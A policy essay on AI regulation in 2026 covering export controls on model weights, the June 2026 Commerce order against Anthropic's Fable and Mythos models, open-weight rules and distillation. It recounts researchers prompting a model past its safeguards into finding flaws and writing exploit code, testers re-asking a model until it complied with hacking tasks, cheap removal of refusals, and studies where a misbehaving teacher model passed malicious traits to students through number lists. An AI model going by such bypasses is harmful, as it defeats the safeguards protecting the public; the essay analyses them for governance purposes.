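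The rule deliberately left two gaps. It exempted open-weight models, so a developer would have needed a licence to send weights to one company in India but not to publish them. It also imposed no new restrictions on remote access. The bureau planned to control where the weights were stored while letting customers around the world keep using the models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The formal repeal came 18 months later, in November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that nobody had enforced the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091.

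Chip export licences still give some control over weights. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes conditions on certain exports to China and Macau that apply when the buyer rents out computing power. The applicant must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, and that prohibited users won't have remote access to the resulting models. These conditions bind only those who need American chips.

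### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

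Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

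The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed none of Mythos' special abilities. The company gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect that model.

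Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, but its comparison is the most specific evidence either side published. It weakens the argument that this one demonstration justified restricting Fable, but it doesn't rule out a worse bypass that nobody had found yet. That could have been the government's real concern, since Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

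The order ended in two stages:

- **26 June.** Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".
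- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to selected organisations.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to test major new models before release.

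The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application normally gets. He added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't voluntarily cooperate with the government before release.

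No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

US export regulations cover two kinds of transfer that matter here. One is sending a controlled item out of the country. The other, called a "deemed export", is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter relied on both. When a user in Paris or a French student in Boston types a question into Fable, the weights stay where they are, and only text comes back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release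 of the model is "a considerable stretch", for several reasons:

- In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that merely having potential access to technology doesn't reveal it, and so isn't a release.
- The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and using a hosted model is similar.
- A deemed export can involve source code, which programmers write and read, but the regulations exclude object code, the version that computers run. People can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet that possibility doesn't make sharing it a release.

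The last of these answers what may be the government's best argument. Distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through ordinary access, so the government could say that giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. Distillation may well be easier than reconstructing source code, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the copier ends up with a different model that has some of the original's abilities, and most users aren't trying to copy anything.

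Congress's actions also suggest that existing law falls short. Rozenshtein points out that export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access to controlled technology. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. The bureau's November 2026 chip rule is consistent with this. It deals with Chinese companies renting computing power abroad by requiring licences for the chips in the data centres, rather than treating each rental as an export of a chip.

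The provisions that Lutnick cited were also a poor fit. One concerns military intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Germans. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology, and the four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed its consultation process.

Harvard Law Review also considers whether the government could have used sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using that law to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

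The government has a much stronger legal basis for restricting the weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and giving a foreign employee direct access to the file probably is a release. But a rule limited to the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been needed to fix the bypass. It would not have affected ordinary users, so this part of the order was the least able to stop a foreign intelligence service from using Fable.

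*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why officials tried anyway. Export law deals with possession of technology, but a hosted model gives foreigners access to a capability without possession. This account supports the government's worry, though it is a better argument for a new law than for the order.

### Can a model's answers be controlled technology?

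Even if remote use doesn't export the model, the text the model returns might itself be a controlled item. Usable plans for a missile guidance system are equally dangerous whether they come from a leaked document or a chatbot. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled goods, regardless of who or what wrote it. On this basis, Just Security argues that existing law clearly covers AI outputs.

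The Law Reform Institute tested whether this happens in practice. It asked models from four leading US developers for information about several categories of military equipment, using straightforward questions and without trying to bypass safeguards. An expert who had done export-control classifications for the State Department helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled, in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, so the test doesn't show whether the information is correct.

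Developers could reply that their models only repeat public information, which the rules exempt. Just Security gives two main reasons why this argument won't always succeed. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one person isn't a publication. The first reason is persuasive when the model produces an original design, but much weaker when it summarises a textbook.

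If some of a hosted model's outputs are controlled, the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, since the user only receives the information. Civil liability under these rules is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. To comply, it would have to classify each answer as the model wrote it, a job that takes human experts hours. It would also have to know each user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same paragraph might be legal to send to a Canadian in Canada, require a licence for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia.

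A theory based on outputs would still not have justified the June order as Lutnick wrote it. He named the two models but no controlled goods that their answers would help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that answers not yet generated look like "potential access", which the bureau has said isn't a release. An order to block answers about a specified type of weapon would be easier to defend and closer to what Anthropic eventually did, which was to improve a filter.

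### While few parties hold the file

Weight controls work best while one company has a capability and nobody has published anything similar. An inspector then has only a handful of sites to check, and money spent on guards, hardware and staff screening protects everything at once. The benefit is mostly time, since SL3 security might keep a new model away from criminals until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. A developer would need SL4 or SL5 to protect against a major state, but only for models whose theft would matter enough to justify it. Requiring SL4 or SL5 for every model above a compute threshold would be very expensive and would protect many models that aren't worth a state's effort to steal.

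The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic still held the weights. If a foreign intelligence service had already copied the file, the order would have cut off defenders and paying customers while the stolen copy kept running.

But even perfect security for the weights doesn't stop a hostile user who only needs answers. A foreign engineer stuck on a radar design can get help from a hosted model without touching its weights. Stopping that person takes filters, identity checks and monitoring, which are controls on use. Nationality is a crude way to decide who gets access. On paper, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off the security team at a hospital in Canada. The list of approved organisations on 26 June was a better idea, since it at least based access on who the users were, but it was too short for a product meant for the general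 public, and Lutnick could rewrite it at any time.

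## What can regulation do once weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the control that let Anthropic switch off its models within hours. After publication, a government can still regulate the companies that distribute, host or use the model, but it can do little about a private copy. Its best chance to limit a dangerous model is before release, and it has that chance only if it has power over the developer.

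### What the developer gives up

Anthropic could roll out its fix for the Fable bypass to every user at once. If it had published the weights, each holder would have had to choose to install the fix, and an attacker would have had no reason to. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes weights also can no longer monitor for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model.

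Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, and fine-tuning away its refusals costs little. The institute's testers hardly needed to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it refused some of their hacking tasks, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

The loss of control also makes these models attractive. A hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can alter or discontinue it. If a regulator could switch off downloaded copies remotely, the hospital could no longer be sure that its model would keep working.

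Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. But people can instead pay a hosting company for access, often at low prices. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same exercise cost about $85 with the closed Claude models AISI used for comparison.

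### How long until an open model catches up

AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that performed most like each open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. No defenders responded to the attack, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises.

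The research group Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for cyber capability, listed in its *Open-weight models*, and another using its general capability index.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. AISI, which used its own tests throughout, found that the cyber gap was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

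If a government restricts a closed model on the day of its release, an open model with similar abilities will probably be available to download four to seven months later. The restriction therefore delays wider access by about that long, which is useful if defenders with access to the closed model use the time to fix flaws. Once the open model is available, the restriction mostly affects the closed model's customers.

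Open models could take longer to match a sudden jump in capability. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict when they will match Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest gains in cyber capability AISI had measured. But open models are already useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits when the fixes were public but users had not yet received them.

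### Five possible rules

| Rule | Who has to obey | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers | Developers in other countries |
| A licence to publish | Developers | Developers in other countries |
| Duties on hosting sites | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | People who share files privately or use foreign sites |
| Limits on business use | Domestic companies | Criminals and private users |
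| Liability | Developers, and companies that modify or deploy a model | Anyone a court can't identify or who can't pay |

Testing an open-weight model calls for a stricter standard than testing a hosted one. Users can remove the model's refusals, so the test has to cover what it can do without them. The Apertus team tested a version with refusals removed before release. Regulators also need a margin for error, because they can't correct a mistake after release and better tools may make the same weights more capable. The US government's 2026 review of frontier models reportedly left out American open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

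**A licence to publish** would let a regulator act on the test results. The regulator could approve or refuse publication outright, or it could require the tiered release that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours, in which a developer widens access in stages. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights 11 days later. A regulator could require several months of hosted access before the weights are published, so that the developer could see how people misuse the model while it can still be changed.

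**Hosting duties** would fall on sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers share their models. A government could order a site to take a model down, but finding every version would be hard. Software can recognise an exact copy from its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked it through a file-sharing network.

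Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if governments choose the right chokepoints. For very large models, the best chokepoint is probably cloud companies, since few attackers own servers that can run them. Cloud companies are a much less useful chokepoint for a small biological model that runs on one graphics card.

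**Limits on business use** became a serious prospect in July 2026, when reports suggested that some US officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals wouldn't obey it. It makes more sense as protection against hidden backdoors in models that help run critical systems such as power grids, but a rule covering only those systems would be enough for that.

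**Liability** gives a developer a financial reason to test before publishing. But victims would struggle to prove which model an attacker used, and whether the harm came from the original weights or a later modification. A serious attack could also cause far more damage than a start-up could pay for. Courts could apply liability more easily to a company that puts a modified model in its own product, since the company chose the model and is easy to find.

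### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act has lighter rules for open models, unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts providers from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers do not qualify if their licence permits only research or if they charge for the model.

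Both data duties, the copyright policy and the training summary, still apply. The distinction is logical, because anyone can study published weights, but the weights don't reveal what the developer trained on. Its effect on safety is odd, however, because a small open developer must account for its use of newspapers and novels but doesn't have to prepare the file the AI Office would consult about the model's design and test results.

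A model loses the exemption if it is classed as having systemic risk, either because it meets the compute threshold or because the Commission designates it. Based on compute alone, Llama 3.1 405B would lose the exemption, while the similarly capable DeepSeek-V3 would keep it. A provider that loses the exemption must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It can't do much of this for copies on other people's computers, so it has to do most of the work before publication.

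Publishing a model in a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market, even if the developer is in China or the United States. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a company still builds the model into a product there, that company becomes the provider and takes on its legal duties. This is a practical way to regulate foreign models because the AI Office can fine the company, but it doesn't affect private users.

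### The argument of July 2026

The reported plan to restrict Chinese models prompted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), organised by the chip company Nvidia. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google signed within days.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose "premature restrictions". On security, they argue that attackers will have advanced AI regardless, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. On economics, they argue that open models let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

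Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, he wrote that his company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He opposed the plan to restrict business use because it would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

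Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about who benefits from broad access. He expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly but producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because defenders can often repair a flaw within days of finding it. However, the Firefox exploits still worked on users who hadn't yet received the repair.

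Mike Masnick answered two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). In the rest of the headline, he accuses the company of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, and argues that restrictions would ensure that the next generation of software runs on foreign models. He also points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and finds it hard to accept complaints about copying from a company that built a library of pirated books.

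Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for suspicion, but Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since people who run open models need chips. What a model would have to do to pass Amodei's test matters more. If testers check only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, almost any developer could pass, and users could then remove the refusals. If they check what the model can do without its refusals, every open model with strong hacking skills might fail. Mandatory testing would then amount to a ban on open models at the frontier, which is close to what Masnick fears. Amodei points to modular training as a possible middle course, since it would let a developer delete dangerous knowledge before publishing. Experiments so far suggest this is more plausible for virology than for hacking.

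### Regulating use instead

An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum argued in early 2026 that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, with stricter duties for uses that could cause more harm. On this view, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans should meet the same standards whether its model is open or closed, and a recipe chatbot should face hardly any requirements.

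This approach has a clear advantage for published weights because it doesn't require anyone to recall them. It also avoids compute thresholds, which go out of date, and leaves researchers free to share models. R Street's *Model Panic* raises a related question, which is reasonable given a gap of four to seven months: whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily.

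Rules on how models may be used work best on organisations that want to stay in business. An inspector can visit a bank and ask for its records. Someone planning a biological attack at home is already breaking the law, so another rule adds little, and punishment after the attack would be a poor remedy for thousands of deaths. Rules on use are a good way to regulate discrimination, unsafe medical advice and similar harms, but they don't replace testing models that could help cause mass casualties.

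### Are weights speech?

A US licensing scheme would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, where the government stops a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

The main precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein share an encryption program he had written or his paper describing it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court settled the question.

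The case for First Amendment protection is weaker for weights than for Bernstein's code. Programmers read source code to learn how an algorithm works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies a rule against open release as an administrative prior restraint. A Lawfare article argues that language models are speech, stressing that developers train them on a body of speech.

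Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that this dispute need not decide the matter. It considers a bill that would restrict a model unless its developer could certify that nobody could reasonably expect it to help cause mass casualties or similar harm. Such a rule targets what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind, even on source code. A rule against models that express certain political views would be much harder to defend.

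Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, because it is unclear how courts would classify weights. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film, it must go to court, prove its case and get a prompt ruling.

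A law could give an agency 60 days to test a model before its weights are published. If the agency did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. To block the release, the agency would have to show a judge that the model had crossed a limit stated in the law, such as a large increase in how often novices complete the steps of making a weapon. The limit would have to be specific so that officials couldn't use it to punish a company they disliked.

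A short deadline, one of these safeguards, protects the developer, but a thorough biological test can take months. The doctrine also relies on punishing a harmful publication afterwards, which helps little when nobody can recall the file. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A court order against one open model could easily become pointless in the same way.

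### China between openness and control

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster notes that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and that Chinese policy has long demanded both. He reasons that the government could stop a release, so it must have judged the risk of recent models acceptable. It has not settled how to balance openness with security and control for future models.

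China has practical reasons to favour publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also wins foreign customers who wouldn't trust a Chinese hosted service. Inside China, banks and the military can run a published model offline, without relying on a supplier who could cut them off.

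In July, China's commerce ministry also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The most restrictive option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Chen Bing, a law professor, has proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic models, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive models would generally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

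On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies, with public consultation open until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running restricted models abroad but exclude access through websites and apps. The June order in the United States did almost the reverse by cutting off hosted access. China's draft would exempt technology already published and simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some new releases could still need a licence.

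One part of the draft combines regulation of training data with regulation of weights. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says it would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The prohibition would depend on a model's training data, whatever its compute or test scores. Officials would need reliable records of that data to apply the rule, since the weights wouldn't directly show what the model was trained on.

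In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, CNAS described the draft as signalling a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open models. That seems a fair description of an unfinished proposal. Some Chinese companies also withhold model weights voluntarily. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the rest of the family.

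### Can one country's rule work alone?

Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Suppose, for illustration, that the best Chinese open model is four months behind the best closed models and the best American one is seven months behind. If the United States prohibited American companies from publishing weights, anyone could still download the stronger Chinese model, so the prohibition would not delay access to that model's capabilities.

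If China alone stopped publishing, the best open model would be the American one, and the gap would grow from four months to seven. A joint rule would widen the gap further, because users would then have to wait for a developer in a third country. But the example holds only if companies don't change their plans, and an American company might publish a stronger model if its Chinese competitors withdrew.

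Restrictions can encourage publication elsewhere. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted Fable, and promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that customers anywhere could run themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models. Many businesses might switch to a good one, but an attacker would choose whichever model was most useful.

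Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to cooperate against biological weapons because it would be in danger too. In September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne.

A national rule could work without other countries adopting it if the country's developers are well ahead and the capability is hard to reproduce. The clearest case would be a biological model trained on laboratory measurements that nobody else has. Refusing to let that model be published would keep its abilities scarce until another laboratory repeated the experiments, which could take years. For general programming and hacking skills, several developers in at least two countries are only months apart, so a government acting alone should expect a short delay at best.

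## What happens when one model's outputs become another model's training data?

Open models may catch up with closed ones within months partly because their developers can train on the closed models' answers. This technique, called distillation, requires neither the stronger model's weights nor the data used to train it. A developer can therefore acquire some of a rival's abilities without breaking rules on model weights or training data.

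### From 5,000 answers to a training set

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper Flash versions (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. With chatbots, they usually treat the teacher's written answers as synthetic data, which means training data that a model produced.

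AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small project from 2024 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University:

1. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.
2. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages.
3. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the examples.

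The last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After training on enough worked solutions, the student begins to write out and check its own steps on new problems. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one two-millionth of the EU's compute threshold.

OpenAI's weights never left its servers, so rules on securing or exporting weights didn't cover what the researchers did. The researchers also didn't need to copy an archive of human writing, although a teacher model's outputs can include passages it has memorised, and any copyright in them still applies.

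Distillation can also undo data filtering. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data but then uses answers from a teacher model trained on those papers, the new model may still pick up some of the knowledge. Hausenloy and colleagues worry most about teacher models outside any regulatory system. They add that even a regulated developer has an early version of its model, from before safety training, that could generate dangerous data.

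One existing data rule applies. In the EU's public summary, developers must state which AI models generated their synthetic data, so a company selling in the EU that trained on a rival's outputs would have to name the rival's model or give a false answer.

### How much ability the student gains

The clearest measurements come from developers who published their method. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model, describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a US school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size with extensive reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers, and it solved only 47%.

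Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a student model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The student, also with 32 billion weights, went from solving 8 of the 30 competition problems to solving 15. Its score on a test of graduate-level science rose less, from 49% to about 57%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost about $14 at the rental price used earlier.

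Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples brought this ability out, which would explain why so few were enough. If so, a thousand answers are unlikely to teach the student a subject missing from its pretraining. Neither team tested dangerous capabilities, and mathematics is an unusually favourable case because developers can easily discard wrong answers.

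It is much harder to say how much distillation has helped any particular Chinese company. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't copy a whole model, and she doubts it is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. According to AsiaOne, a US official said the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies has compared one of their models with a version trained without the outputs of American models.

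### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A developer who reads synthetic data to remove anything undesirable can miss traits that the data passes on to the next model. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted any reply containing anything else. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

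A preference for owls is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher model to behave badly. Students trained on numbers it generated sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, even though the team had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because related models store information in similar ways, so adjusting the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves its other weights towards the teacher's. The same adjustment would not have this side effect in an unrelated model.

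*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports more conditions for the effect. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The team trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told to love an animal, then counted how often the students named that animal.

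| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the add-on | For wolves, 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, against 9% before training |
| Full fine-tuning, with no add-on | The effect disappeared |
| Different background instructions in training and testing | The effect mostly disappeared; without any instructions in testing, the 50% fell to 13% |
| Model family | It worked in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 |
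| Animal | Cats, eagles, owls and wolves transferred, but dolphins did not |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the fine-tuning method. This reassuring conclusion may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

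Filtering by content isn't enough for a regulator when the data comes from a model, because no reviewer could find the love of wolves in a list of three-digit numbers. A record of which model wrote the data would be more useful, since it would let a developer avoid teachers that are closely related to the student and have known problems. The risk is probably greater when a company trains on the outputs of its own earlier models than when it distils a rival's. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists three earlier OpenAI models as sources, but doesn't show whether they share a base model with Astra.

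In these experiments, language models passed on preferences and attitudes, not technical knowledge. The results give no reason to think that a student model could learn virology from lists of numbers.

### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", in a letter quoted by Defense One (2026). Anthropic published more detailed allegations on 23 February. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

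- **MiniMax:** over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools.
- **Moonshot:** over 3.4 million, on similar tasks as well as data analysis and computer vision.
- **DeepSeek:** over 150,000, on reasoning tasks. Some asked Claude to grade answers, which DeepSeek could use in reinforcement learning. Others asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

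If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, only 0.2% of the text used to pretrain Apertus. That is still a lot for fine-tuning, since MiniMax's exchanges alone outnumber the examples in the main fine-tuning set for Apertus 1.5 by more than three to one. DeepSeek's share was much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges, but the s1 experiment shows that even far fewer examples can matter if they are well chosen.

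In an April White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. He conceded that the resulting models don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. AsiaOne reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments.

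In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

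Two of the advisory's claims need caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first came out, so the claim could only be true of later versions. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable was available for less than three weeks in total before K3's release on 16 July. That would be fast but possible, since Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

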